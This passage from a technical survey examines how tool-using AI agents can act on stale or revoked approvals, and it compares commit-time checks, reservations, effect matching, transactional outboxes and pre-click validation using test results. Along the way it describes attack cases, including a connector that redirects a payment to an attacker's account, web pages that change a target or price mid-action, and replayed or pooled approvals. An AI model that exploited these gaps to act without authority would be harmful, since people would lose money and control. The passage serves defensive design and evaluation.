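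The fix is to include an identifier for the candidate in every signed piece of evidence and to refuse any set whose identifiers differ. This took 88 lines of code across Santos-Grueiro's test systems. In a trial with LangChain, his checker refused a pooled pair of approvals, while the same checker without the identifier comparison let the change through. However, he built all the pooling cases himself and reports none from a real product. The failure also requires at least two approvals for the same action, so it poses little risk to a company where one person approves each payment.

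### Reservations between two services

The transaction at the start of this section assumed that one database held everything. Where the approvals and the payments are in separate services, a reservation divides the check between them:

1. The approval service receives a request for a reservation for this exact payment. In one transaction, it confirms that approval 3 is in force and issues a signed reservation that expires a few seconds later.
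2. The payment service receives the reservation with the payment request. In one transaction, it confirms that the reservation matches the payment, has not expired and has not been used, and that the supplier's record is still at version 7. It then uses up the reservation and records the payment.

Each service atomically checks only the facts it owns. If the manager withdraws approval 3 before the first step, the approval service issues nothing. A withdrawal between the two steps doesn't stop the payment, because the payment service doesn't check approval 3 again. In Santos-Grueiro's test with a simulated clock, the approval service issues a reservation at tick 10 that expires at tick 12, and the approver withdraws at tick 11. The payment service still accepts the reservation up to tick 12. It rejects the reservation at tick 13, and it rejects a second use at any time.

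A reservation can remain valid after the approval it came from has ended, but only for a limited time. Suppose a reservation is meant to last for a time τ, and each service's clock is wrong by at most ε. In the worst case, the approval service's clock is fast by ε, so it records an expiry that is ε too late. The payment service's clock is slow by ε, so it accepts the reservation until ε after the recorded expiry. The reservation therefore ends at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issued it. If τ is ten seconds and both clocks are within 50 milliseconds of the true time, that is 10.1 seconds.

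For the invoice, this shortens the gap from three days to about ten seconds. Whether a payment in those ten seconds is "authorised" depends on the definition. Under commit-time authorisation it is, because the reservation is a valid grant until it expires, but a manager who withdrew at tick 11 and saw the money leave at tick 12 might disagree. Because the approval service issued the reservation, it could notify the manager that the withdrawal will become final only after ten seconds.

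Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY* (2026) also issues a single-use permit for an exact action, but immediately before acting, the sink checks whether the original approval still stands. Withdrawing the approval therefore invalidates a permit that is already on its way to the sink. This check needs the approval's current status, which is easy to get in their prototype because it acts on a simulated world inside one program. If the approvals are in another service, either the lookup becomes a separate check with a gap before the action, or the two services need a transaction that spans both.

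### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro checked his model with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Of the 139 theorems, 31 are the paper's own statements, 88 are supporting steps and 20 are counterexamples showing that a weaker check or a missing assumption lets something through. The main results are that the rule always selects a whole candidate, that no unauthorised effect occurs in any sequence of events if all effects pass through atomic sinks, and that a reservation transfers authority exactly once. Another result is that if the policy requires the version as a premise, every candidate the rule accepts contains a live approval given at the current version, which rules out the invoice example with approvals 3 and 4.

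These results depend on assumptions that the proofs do not test. The services that vouch for facts must be honest, each candidate must have a unique identifier, and each piece of evidence must come from the system named as its issuer. Lean can't show that an approval service records approvals correctly. The result about versions also requires that no record return to an earlier version number. If an administrator restored the supplier database from Monday's backup, later edits could bring the record back to version 7 with different content, and approval 3 would wrongly appear current.

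The model counts time in whole ticks and accepts a reservation on its last tick, while the program measures nanoseconds and rejects a reservation at the exact moment it expires. The proofs also set no limit on how long the database takes to finish writing after it checks the clock, so a payment can reach the disk slightly after its reservation has expired. The model leaves out the cryptographic code, crashes and recovery, how to undo changes that involve several services, and what the agent intended. The proofs are good evidence that the rule is coherent and that its single-use logic works, but weaker evidence about any particular program that implements it.

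### Testing the checks

The first set of enforcement tests used three small systems that each held both the approvals and the records: a browser application, a ticket service and a store of code branches. Santos-Grueiro ran eight cases on each system under four defences, for a total of 96 runs. In half of the cases, the action was still authorised when it ran. In the other half, the action had lost a necessary fact, had lost its authority just after the preflight check, or carried forged or incomplete evidence.

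With no defence, all 12 unauthorised actions went through. Rechecking the record before acting stopped three of them but missed nine, including every case in which the change came after the check. A sink that checked the full rule in its own transaction stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 authorised actions. Adding CommitGate in front of that sink gave the same result, except that CommitGate could name the missing item when evidence was missing. In these runs, the atomic sink provided all the enforcement, and CommitGate helped mainly with diagnosis.

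In the second set of runs, the approvals and the tickets were in separate services. Five language models each prepared a change to a ticket three times for every combination of four cases and five defences, giving 300 runs. The ticket, its version and the requested change stayed the same throughout, and only the approval changed.

| Defence | Approval replaced before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
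|---|---|---|
| None | change applied | change applied |
| If-Match on the ticket | change applied | change applied |
| Agent's program rechecks both services | refused | change applied |
| Two-stage recheck without a shared lock | refused | change applied |
| CommitGate with a reservation | refused | refused |

All five defences allowed the change when the approval was intact or when a fresh alternative approval existed. If-Match did no better than no defence, because the ticket's version never changed. The rechecks helped only when the approval had changed early enough for them to detect it.

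The 300 runs provide only 20 distinct results, because the models wrote their requests before anything changed and all 15 runs of each combination ended the same way. In every run with a withdrawal, the withdrawal came before the approval service issued the reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawals during a reservation's life only with the simulated clock, and in those tests the reservation took precedence over the withdrawal.

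For the third set he added the check to LangChain's approval step, which took 187 lines of code. In 12 scripted cases, the original software applied 14 changes, eight of them without authority. The protected version refused six attempts before the tool ran and three more at the sink, one of them because of a withdrawal that arrived after the first check. He then let five models choose their own tools, and somebody else changed the ticket or the approval while the run waited for the reviewer. The models submitted 28 changes for approval. The original software applied all 28 without authority, and the protected version refused all 28 in the matching runs. A more careful model would not have helped, because no model had a turn between the change to the ticket or approval and the execution.

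These perfect scores partly follow from how the tests are judged. The judge is a program that reads the services' own logs afterwards and decides whether each change was authorised, using the same rule that the sink enforces. If the sink has no bugs, the judge will find no unauthorised changes. Santos-Grueiro did test whether the judge was copying the preflight check's verdict. When he fed false information to the preflight on all three of the first systems, the preflight passed the requests, but the judge still marked the resulting changes as unauthorised. He acknowledges that the tests can't detect a mistake in the policy itself, which would affect both the sink and the judge.

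In one of the LangChain cases, the verdict depended heavily on the policy. All five models put two changes to the same ticket into one message, and the reviewer approved both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the protected software refused the second. The original software applied it, and the judge counted that as unauthorised. The reviewer would probably have wanted both changes, but the policy tied each approval to the whole ticket, so the refusal was correct under that policy.

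A narrower premise avoids some of these refusals. On the three original systems, he compared evidence tied only to the facts that matter for the action with a counter that goes up whenever anything in the service changes. Under the protected defences, both stopped all six unauthorised actions, but the narrow evidence let all nine harmless cases through and the counter let none through. The wrongful refusals and the failures of weaker checks are therefore more informative than the absence of unauthorised actions under the protected defences.

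### A rival figure of 44.5%

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reports a much worse result for a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's mechanism, earlier called CommitGuard. The reimplementation let invalid effects through in 44.5% of attacks, compared with 25% for Shu's own design, BSC-R.

The two designs have much in common. When BSC-R approves an action, it computes

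w = MAC(action, state, nonce)

where a MAC is a digest that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The state contains the facts that give the action its authority, among them who is acting, for whom, with what powers and under which version of the policy. At commit the sink works out the current state for itself and compares. It also checks that nobody has withdrawn the authority, and it uses up the nonce in the same step as the effect.

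Shu first tested BSC-R on 10,302 proposed actions from a public benchmark for attacks on agents, after a separate program had changed the circumstances of some of them, making 4,403 invalid. A check at the time of approval let all the invalid actions through. Binding only the action let through 2,665, and binding only the state let through 1,719. BSC-R blocked every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Shu had discarded an earlier version of this experiment because it was circular. The corrected result supports checking both the request and the authority, since each check alone missed more than a third of the invalid actions.

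The 44.5% comes from a different test, which Zheng and Yang built for CONTINUITY. It runs 20 variations of 32 kinds of fault in each of four settings, for a total of 2,560 attacks. CONTINUITY itself let none through. Many of the faults occur before any permit exists. In one of their examples, a company approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a faulty connector translates that name into an attacker's bank account. A permit issued after the translation matches the attacker's account, and nobody has withdrawn any authority. To stop this payment, the sink needs signed evidence that the account belongs to merchant 9.

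Santos-Grueiro replies that Shu's reimplementation used a different policy and sink from his, and that the test includes requirements about where values came from and how they changed. His reply is fair about the percentage. A policy can require evidence for the translation from "merchant 9" to an account, so the result depends on whether the policy's writer thought to include that requirement. The reimplementation also handled none of the replay cases correctly, although his reservations block a second use, so it seems to have lacked part of his design. The percentage also depends on which attacks were listed. The variations of a fault differ in details such as names and amounts, and Zheng and Yang warn that they don't estimate how likely an attack is in practice.

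CONTINUITY's perfect score has the same limitation. Santos-Grueiro ran its unmodified code on 15 cases of his own. The code refused the withdrawn approvals, but it carried out a permit given when the ticket was at version 7, even though the ticket had since reached version 8, because CONTINUITY's permits don't include the ticket's version. Each design does well on the facts its author chose to include. Shu draws the same conclusion from BSC-R's 25%, most of which came from requirements that BSC-R doesn't represent.

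An atomic check can therefore guarantee only that the listed facts hold when the payment commits. It also relies on the sink having a full description of the effect in advance. If nobody listed the database trigger that adds a notification to the status change, every check passes and the notification goes out anyway.

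## Holding effects back until they match the approval

Zhang and colleagues' runtime, EffectMatch, compares provisional changes with an approval. The approver accepts a list of changes in advance, and any change outside that list stops the commit, so the runtime can catch unlisted side effects.

Checking the request alone can't ensure that the effects match the approval. Suppose two copies of the company's database differ only in the trigger, and the agent sends both the same command to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The digests match and the approval is in force both times, but in one copy the trigger also inserts a notification. An approver who sees only the request must give the same answer for both, and so either lets the notification through or blocks a harmless update.

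Zhang and colleagues built 38 such pairs, each with a harmless and a harmful case that looked identical before execution. Anyone judging only from what is visible at that point who admits x of the harmless cases can stop at most 38 − x of the harmful ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, admitted eight harmless cases and stopped 30 harmful ones. Comparing the results with the approval gave the right answer in all 76 cases. A more capable model with the same information would face the same limit. It could do better if it also read the trigger's definition, but somebody would have to know that the trigger matters and keep track of every other rule that might run.

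### Exact, diverged or indeterminate

The *approved outcome*, A, is the collection of lasting changes that the approver accepts for one execution. The *execution outcome*, E, is the collection of lasting changes that the execution produced. Both count repeats, so two identical notifications are not the same as one. For the invoice:

```
A = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid }
E = { invoice 4711 status: pending → paid,  insert notification for 4711 }
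```

Complete(E) means that E contains every change the action made within a boundary that somebody fixed beforehand. There must also be evidence that this action, and nothing else, made each of those changes. The result is then one of three:

```
exact           Complete(E) holds and E = A
diverged        Complete(E) holds and E ≠ A
indeterminate   nobody has established Complete(E)
```

The invoice example counts as diverged because E has an extra change. A missing change or a wrong value would also count as diverged. If the observer might have missed something, the result is indeterminate, even when everything it observed matches A.

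The application or the task's owner supplies A, and the database supplies the evidence for E. If the agent supplied either one, it would be vouching for itself.

The comparison also depends on how much detail the lists contain. If they record only how many rows changed in each table, two imports of 200 customers look the same even if one import has a customer's name wrong. If they record every write, changing a value and then restoring it counts as two changes, while comparing the records before and after shows none. The company has to choose the level of detail before the action runs.

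### Invoice 4711 in an open transaction

The following steps change the invoice's status in the company's own database, where a rollback is possible:

1. On Monday, the application works out A from the request, the current records and the company's rules. The manager confirms it, and EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state of the task and to a single execution.
2. On Thursday, EffectMatch confirms that the approval still applies and marks it as used. No command has run yet.
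3. EffectMatch looks for every route by which the command could leave a lasting effect. It stops if any route is neither observed nor blocked.
4. It opens a transaction, locks the tables it is watching and runs the command. It also makes the database run any triggers that would normally wait until the commit.
5. It collects the changes. EffectMatch has its own triggers on the watched tables, and they record the notification as well as the status change.
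6. It compares E with A, finds the notification and rolls back the transaction. The invoice is still pending, and the notification is gone.
7. It saves the rejection. Later tasks, such as reconciling the accounts, have to read that record before they start, so they don't go ahead.

If E had equalled A, EffectMatch would have issued a single-use permit for this transaction, rechecked the approval and the database's configuration, and committed.

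### Seeing every change

Complete(E) is the hard condition, because a list of observed changes doesn't show that nothing else changed. A trigger might call a function that writes to another database or contacts a server. Neither effect would appear in the watched tables, and rolling back the transaction wouldn't undo either one.

EffectMatch therefore restricts what can run. For PostgreSQL, a widely used database, it accepts only registered tables, triggers and functions, and it rejects unsupported extensions and open links to other databases. In the tests on public database tasks, it monitored 11 to 13 tables per task, including some that the task did not need. Monitoring only the tables named in the approval would miss the notification.

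These restrictions limit where a company can use EffectMatch. Zhang and colleagues implemented three of the 21 database tasks in the public benchmark MCPMark. Ten of the others needed further setup or business rules, and five asked the agent to create functions, triggers or access rules. Nobody ran EffectMatch on these tasks, so they aren't failures, but they indicate how much work each new kind of task requires. Even for the supported tasks, EffectMatch relies on administrators not changing roles or function code while a command is running.

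The locks are also why the approver has to accept A in advance. If the command ran on Monday, and the manager was shown the actual changes before a commit on Thursday, the watched tables would stay locked for three days and nobody else could update them.

### Testing EffectMatch

The main tests use STATE-Bench, a public set of simulated shopping, customer-support and travel tasks. For 12 of them, Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved outcome from the customer's request and the initial records before running anything. In one task, a customer wants to cancel any items in an order that can still be cancelled. The phone has arrived but its case has not shipped, so the approved outcome cancels the case, refunds 35 and leaves the phone purchase unchanged. The researchers then introduced faults, such as raising the refund to 36.

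They also ran a larger comparison on 206 tasks, using the saved result of an earlier clean run as the approved outcome. The table counts the runs in which each method saved a wrong result. The middle method works on a private copy and discards it if any tool reports an error.

| Fault | No check | Discard on a tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks: missing write | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
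| 12 tasks: repeated write | 9 of 36 | 9 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 tasks: altered value | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 12 tasks: extra field changed | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| 206 tasks: missing write | 354 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |
| 206 tasks: repeated write | 138 of 618 | 138 of 618 | 0 of 618 |

Repeating a write changed the outcome in only three of the 12 tasks, which leaves 39 combinations of task and fault with a wrong result, or 117 runs at three runs each. EffectMatch rejected all 117 and saved the 27 runs in which the repeated write did no harm. A rule that discards a run when a tool reports an error saved all 117 wrong results and blocked 12 of the 27 harmless runs. It also discarded 21 of the 618 clean runs in the larger set, because a tool had reported an error from which the run later recovered.

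The zeros have the same weakness as the perfect scores in Santos-Grueiro's tests, because the same rule is used for both enforcement and judging. They are still evidence that EffectMatch observed the injected faults and didn't refuse good outcomes. They provide little evidence about how hard it is to write A. The researchers wrote the rules for the 12 tasks by hand and left out requests that were still ambiguous. A company would need such rules for its own work.

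A test on the three database tasks compared EffectMatch with AgentSpec, which checks each call against written rules. AgentSpec stopped all nine commands that explicitly included an extra write. It accepted all 27 in which a trigger added a write, removed a row or altered a value, because the command itself broke no rule. EffectMatch rejected all 27. In a separate test with the ToolSandbox benchmark, agents that left an unrequested reminder still passed the benchmark's goal checks in all 12 runs.

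Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time. Without the comparison, it committed every wrong result in the 27 database runs and the 117 business runs. Six smaller tests had 20 runs each, and the failure occurred in every run:

| Part removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Complete observation | EffectMatch committed an extra write that it hadn't recorded |
| Check on who supplied A | It accepted an approved outcome from an untrusted source |
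| Single use of the approval | A replay repeated an external effect |
| Saved record of a mismatch | A later task started anyway |
| Link between permit and held result | It checked a version marked "paid" and committed one marked "cancelled" |
| Fresh look at the configuration | It committed after somebody had widened the database's permissions |

Live agents then carried out six tasks in three configurations, with and without EffectMatch, for 108 runs. Every run reached the correct result, so this test shows only whether EffectMatch interferes with correct work. It did in three of its 54 runs, where the agent never called the tool that ends the task and the correct result stayed in the private copy. The researchers changed the surrounding program so that it triggered the final check itself, and all three reruns succeeded.

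The recovery test included 90 runs that finished normally and another 450 in which the process was stopped at a chosen point. After each run, two new processes were started to see whether dependent work would continue. No dependent work continued without a valid result. In 90 of the interrupted runs, the process stopped after saving the business records but before saving its decision. Dependent work stayed blocked in all 90 even though the records were correct, and the prototype had no automatic way to resolve this.

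### Releasing a whole task at once

EffectMatch checks the changes it observes against an approved list, but some problems depend on how information moved between steps. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a system failure. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but together they may reveal the key.

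Cordon treats the task as one transaction. It writes file changes to a private copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and holds outgoing messages in an *outbox*. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs even if the key no longer appears word for word. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the whole chain against the company's policy and the user's permissions. It then either makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages, or discards both.

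Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent completed the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five too late, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, and the stand-ins copied the general approach of other defences, so the figures don't rank actual products. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon can't hold back effects it can't detect, such as a plugin's hidden side effects. It either blocks such operations or records that they escaped its control.

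When several agents share the same records, a runtime also has to decide when it is safe to release an effect. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, sort effects by whether the system can delay or undo them:

| Kind of effect | Example | Before release | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | a database change, a refundable booking | runs at once | Atomix runs an action that reverses it |
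| Bufferable | writing a local file | waits | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | an email, a bank transfer | waits, and the agent learns that it is queued | Atomix discards it |

Once all the calls in a transaction have finished, Atomix *seals* it, so nobody can add further reads or effects. Each read and effect has a number that gives its place in the order of work, and e(T) is the highest number in transaction T. For every resource r, such as an invoice record, Atomix keeps a *frontier*, which rises when all earlier work on that resource has ended. The transaction may commit only if

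frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

If an earlier transaction has changed something since T read it, T fails and starts again. Because Atomix runs reversible effects immediately, people outside it can see them before the commit. Somebody might see invoice 4711 marked as paid and act on it before Atomix changes it back.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate for irreversible effects with 500 messages that should not have been sent, because the surrounding transaction failed. Atomix sent none of them. A *saga*, a workflow that reverses completed steps after a failure, sent 400, since no later step can unsend an email. Restarting from a saved checkpoint sent 200. Every method delivered all 500 legitimate messages. Two older techniques also sent no invalid messages, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix sent 300 invalid messages when the researchers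 deliberately misclassified email, so the result depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

### A ready transaction without an approval

Even a transaction that is ready to commit may lack authority. Santos-Grueiro showed this by combining Atomix with CommitGate, his checker for commit-time authorisation. An agent tried to publish a change under five conditions, each starting with a valid approval. He ran each condition through two release routes, once with the authority checks and once without, for 20 runs in all. Both routes gave the results shown in the table.

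| State of the approval | Resource checks only | Authority checks added |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | published | published |
| Expired | published without authority | refused before the sink |
| Withdrawn before the first check | published without authority | refused before the sink |
| Withdrawn after the first check | published without authority | refused at the sink |
| One withdrawn, another still valid | published | published |

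The resource checks let through ten publications, six of them unauthorised. With the authority checks, only the four authorised publications went ahead. Atomix's conditions for release were met in every run, because the earlier work had finished and the resource hadn't changed.

Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix to let the application decide whether an action makes sense, and they provide a hook for such a check before the commit. A company that adopts transactions for its agents but leaves the hook empty will still pay invoice 4711 after the manager has withdrawn the approval. A hook that runs separately from the write would also leave a gap between the check and the write, so two of the six refusals had to happen at the sink.

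### When the bank doesn't reply

Transfers and emails can wait in an outbox, but they usually can't be carried out provisionally and inspected, so each request has to be compared with the approval before it is sent. For such services, EffectMatch restricts the requests that pass through it and ties them to the approval. In the stricter version, it builds the request itself from the approved outcome, holds the only credential for the service and attaches an idempotency key. Afterwards it reads back what it can of the result. If the result is wrong or unclear, EffectMatch can block later tasks, but in the case of a transfer the money has already been sent.

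Suppose the runtime sends the bank a request to pay the 8,400 euros for invoice 4711 and times out waiting for a reply. The request may have been lost, the bank may have paid and its reply may have been lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment. The runtime can't distinguish these cases because each produces the same timeout. Retrying after a successful payment would bring the supplier's total to 16,800 euros, while giving up after a lost request would leave the supplier unpaid.

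With an idempotency key, the runtime can retry a payment without knowing whether the first request arrived. If the bank has already paid under that key, it returns the first result. If it doesn't recognise the key, it makes the payment.

This works only if the bank records the key in the same step as the payment and keeps it for as long as anyone might retry. The runtime must also save the key before the first attempt. If it crashes and creates a new key after restarting, the bank will treat the retry as a new payment.

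In one test by Mohammadi and colleagues, on simulated retail tasks, duplicate deliveries caused less trouble than errors that occurred after an effect but before the reply. When the only faults were duplicates, 67% of 30 tasks ended cleanly with Atomix and 73% without protection, a difference that could easily be chance. When the faults were those errors, 63% ended cleanly with Atomix and 30% without protection. The researchers tested the part of Atomix that preserves keys across crashes only with small unit tests on one machine, and they don't claim that it prevents every duplicate in a larger system.

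Reading the bank's records is another way to find out whether the payment went through, but it can mislead. The records may show a payment of 8,400 euros to the right supplier that was for a different invoice, 4712. In a test on GitHub, EffectMatch reread an issue after updating it and detected all 40 cases in which the title had changed separately, but rereading couldn't show who had changed it. The bank's record therefore needs to include the key or the invoice number. If the payment isn't listed, the request may still be on its way.

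### A spent approval after a crash

EffectMatch marks the approval as used before it sends the payment, and a crash doesn't reverse that. If the process stops after this step, the restarted process finds a used approval and may be unable to determine whether the payment request was sent. If a crash made the approval usable again, a process that crashed just after paying could pay twice. But a crash just before sending also leaves the approval used, so the manager has to approve the payment again, even though it was never sent.

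The designs differ on retries. Chen and colleagues allow Cordon to resend an effect if it has evidence, tied to the idempotency key, that the first attempt didn't complete. Zhang and colleagues treat a retry as a new effect that needs a new approval. Requiring a new approval is safer if the bank handles keys badly, but if the bank is reliable, the manager spends time preventing a duplicate that the key would have prevented anyway.

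If the money has gone to the wrong account, or the supplier has received it twice, the only remedy is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the first. For a payment, that is usually a refund, which the recipient may refuse or delay. A correction to a mistaken email can't make anyone forget the original. Compensation also needs its own approval, because a manager who agreed to pay invoice 4711 hasn't agreed to reclaim money from the supplier.

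Compensation may be necessary even when every request was correct. Suppose the agent has permission to pay the invoice and to email the supplier that the money is on its way. Atomix has to release the two effects one after the other, so the second can keep failing after the first has already happened. Mohammadi and colleagues note that a runtime can't prevent this unless the bank and the email service support a shared commit, which ordinary services don't. When it happens, Atomix stops and records which effect went out. Sending the payment first is better because a late email is easier to fix than an email about a payment that was never sent.

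## Shortening the gap where no atomic step exists

All the designs so far require the system that carries out the action to offer a transaction, a conditional write or at least an idempotency key. Suppose the company's bank offers only a website built for people. The agent opens the payment page, reads the supplier's saved account, decides the details are right and clicks "Pay". The page has nowhere to enter approval 3 or the version of the supplier's record, and the bank pays whatever the click submits.

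The agent can't freeze a web page while it decides. Jiang and colleagues explain that people don't need such a function, and that it would conflict with how modern pages update themselves. On the desktop, Xu (2026) notes in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* that the agent would have to freeze the whole operating system, which would break programs that need to keep running.

But the agent can check the page again just before it clicks. This needs nothing from the bank, works on almost any page, takes a fraction of a second and removes most of the risk from accidental changes. If the details on a page change once an hour on average, the chance of a change during ten seconds of reasoning is about one in 360. If the agent checks again 0.13 seconds before the click, as in a test by Jiang and colleagues, the chance of a change after that check is about one in 28,000. A company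 that has to use such a site may have no better option, short of having a person make the payment.

### Three defences for tool calls

The same gap exists between one tool call and the next. Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark for it, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public test set in which agents work with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. This failure requires a call that reads something and a later call that relies on it, so they removed tasks that need only one tool call. They also removed tasks meant for testing planted instructions, which left 66 tasks.

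Each task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. Lilienthal and Hong checked these sequences by hand to see whether a later call depends on something an earlier call read still being true. They labelled 56 of the 66 tasks vulnerable, meaning that a change between the two calls could matter. Nobody made such a change, so 56 is not a count of attacks or wrong results.

They then tried three defences with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The first, *prompt rewriting*, changes the user's instruction before the agent makes a plan. For example, an instruction to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes an instruction to open the file only if it exists at that moment. The number of vulnerable plans, again labelled by hand, fell from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the tasks were so explicit that the model had little choice of tools. Rewording also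 can't combine two tools, one that reads a record and another that changes it, into a single step.

*State integrity monitoring* aims to detect risky sequences automatically. GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and marks every pair in which the first call reads something that the second could change. A separate program follows the agent's calls and intervenes when a marked pair appears. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own set and 14% of those in the set planned by the agent. Its scores for separating vulnerable from safe sequences were 0.62 and 0.57 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program takes only the tools into account, whereas the people who labelled the tasks also considered the user's request.

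*Tool fusing* combines a marked pair into one tool, so the model doesn't reason between the two calls. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong call the fused tool atomic, but it only runs the two calls in quick succession. Unless the service itself locks the data, another program can still change it during that gap.

A further problem appears in one of their logs. A user asks the agent to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and to reply there. The agent reads the messages and writes its reply. The monitor then detects a risky pair and swaps in a fused tool, which fetches the list of channels and sends the message. The log contains no step that compares the new list with the old one. If Alice had deleted her question in the meantime, the reply would presumably have gone out anyway. A fused tool for invoice 4711 would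 need code that reads the supplier's account, compares it with the approved one and pays only if they match.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed *trajectories* (the calls an agent actually made during a task) that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average gap fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The shorter gap is the more reliable result, because the drop from 12% to 8% amounts to about three tasks. The paper also doesn't explain why only 12% of executed trajectories were vulnerable when 55 of 66 plans, or 83%, were. The 12% may count only what the monitor flagged, since finding 14% of 56 vulnerable tasks would give about eight, which is 12% of 66. In that case, the 12% and 8% figures both leave out most of the vulnerable trajectories.

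### The same click on a different target

On a web page, the change can happen within a single step, after the agent looks at the page and before it clicks. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) described an agent that plans from a still image of the page and can't see what happens afterwards. Jiang and colleagues later turned this into a benchmark, DynWeb. Their attacker controls a website that the agent visits, but not the agent, the model or the browser.

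They define the failure as follows. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks and s_u its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The failure occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

The first condition isn't enough by itself, since a clock on the page can tick without affecting the payment. The second means the agent issues the action it planned, but the action now refers to something else. For example, the button at the point where the agent clicks might have been "Continue reading" when it looked and "Subscribe now" when it acted.

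DynWeb has nine cases that the researchers built themselves:

| Change | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 | A subscription window covers the link to an article |
| Data | 4 | A ticket rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 |
| Expiry | 2 | A one-time login code expires before the agent submits it |

Expiry fits the definition less well, because the agent enters the same code in the same field and only the website's response has changed. The harm is also different, since the agent may keep requesting new codes and failing to enter them in time, and so never finish the task.

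The researchers added five real websites. eBay and Amazon have rotating promotions, Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap have changing prices, and Google Sheets lets several people edit the same cell. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. Every agent failed every data and expiry case. Seven also failed all five layout cases, while the other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) resisted them all.

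Those three agents act on elements of the page. Each tells the browser to click a particular button, identified by its place or name in the page's underlying structure. If an advertisement pushes the button down, the click still reaches it, and if the button is gone, the action usually fails. An agent that clicks coordinates picks a point on the screen, and the browser sends the click to whatever is there. How an agent reads the page matters less than how it clicks. Midscene, for example, reads the page's structure but clicks coordinates, and it failed every layout case.

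Neither design helps when the price or the receiving account changes, because the "Buy" or "Pay" button is still the same element in the same place. An agent can click the intended button and still pay the wrong amount or the wrong account. A file descriptor has the same limitation, since it keeps referring to the same file when the file's contents change.

These results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers set the changes on their own pages to happen while the agent was planning. In the Yahoo Finance case, the agent has to report a current share price that changes every few seconds, so an agent that needs ten seconds to answer is almost bound to fail.

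### Looking again before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence is *pre-execution validation*. When the agent looks at the page, a small program starts recording changes to it, using two built-in browser functions. One detects elements that appear or disappear and changes to text or selected properties, such as where a link leads or whether a button is disabled. The other detects changes in the size of visible elements. The program is meant to ignore purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.

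Just before the agent acts, the program checks whether it has recorded any changes. If it hasn't, the action goes ahead. If it has, the program cancels the action and alerts the user, without checking whether the changes affect the action.

For invoice 4711, this would catch an account number that changes on the page while the model is reasoning. It wouldn't catch one changed on Tuesday, because the program starts recording only when the agent looks at the page on Thursday. The agent's software must therefore first compare the account and amount on the page with what the manager approved on Monday. Validation can then protect only the last few seconds. It also follows changes only in the page itself and in embedded frames from the same website, not in frames from other sites, which many pages use for advertisements and card payments.

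The researchers tested the defence on one of the ten agents, OpenAI's openai-cua-sample-app. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if the problem occurred in any run. Without the defence, the agent failed all 14. Warning the model in its instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference. With validation, the agent failed none.

Validation added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model usually takes 5 to 15 seconds to reason. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the action. If planning takes 10 seconds, that gap is about 77 times shorter than without validation.

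Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts of a page can cause needless pauses, but they didn't measure how often. Their success rate doesn't show this either, because their cases test what happens when something on the page changes. A program that cancelled every action would also have prevented every failure. If a price changes every few seconds and an agent plans for ten seconds, validation would stop the agent almost every time, even if the price stayed well below the user's limit.

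In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often checks on a database block writes unnecessarily. They took 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and changed something just before each write. In 1,600 cases the change was harmless, for example a new entry in an audit record. A check that blocked the write after any change in the database stopped all 1,600. A check on the version of the record concerned stopped 80%. A third check tested only the conditions the operation needs, such as whether the job had really failed, and stopped none.

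The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the percentages don't carry over to web pages. But Jiang and colleagues' rule is closer to the first two checks than to the third. For the ticket, a narrower rule would require only that the ticket still be the right one and cost at most $600. Like any written policy, such a rule covers only the conditions somebody listed. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers not listed in their conditions, such as an expired approval. The narrow check missed all five, while the version check stopped three.

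### How fast the facts change

How much a shorter gap helps depends on how quickly the facts change. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied this without an attacker, using five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a sensor network that changes its radio settings. A fixed rule checked whether each proposed action was acceptable, then checked it again after the simulation had moved on. After eight steps, 3.4% to 24.7% of the initially correct approvals were no longer correct, depending on the system.

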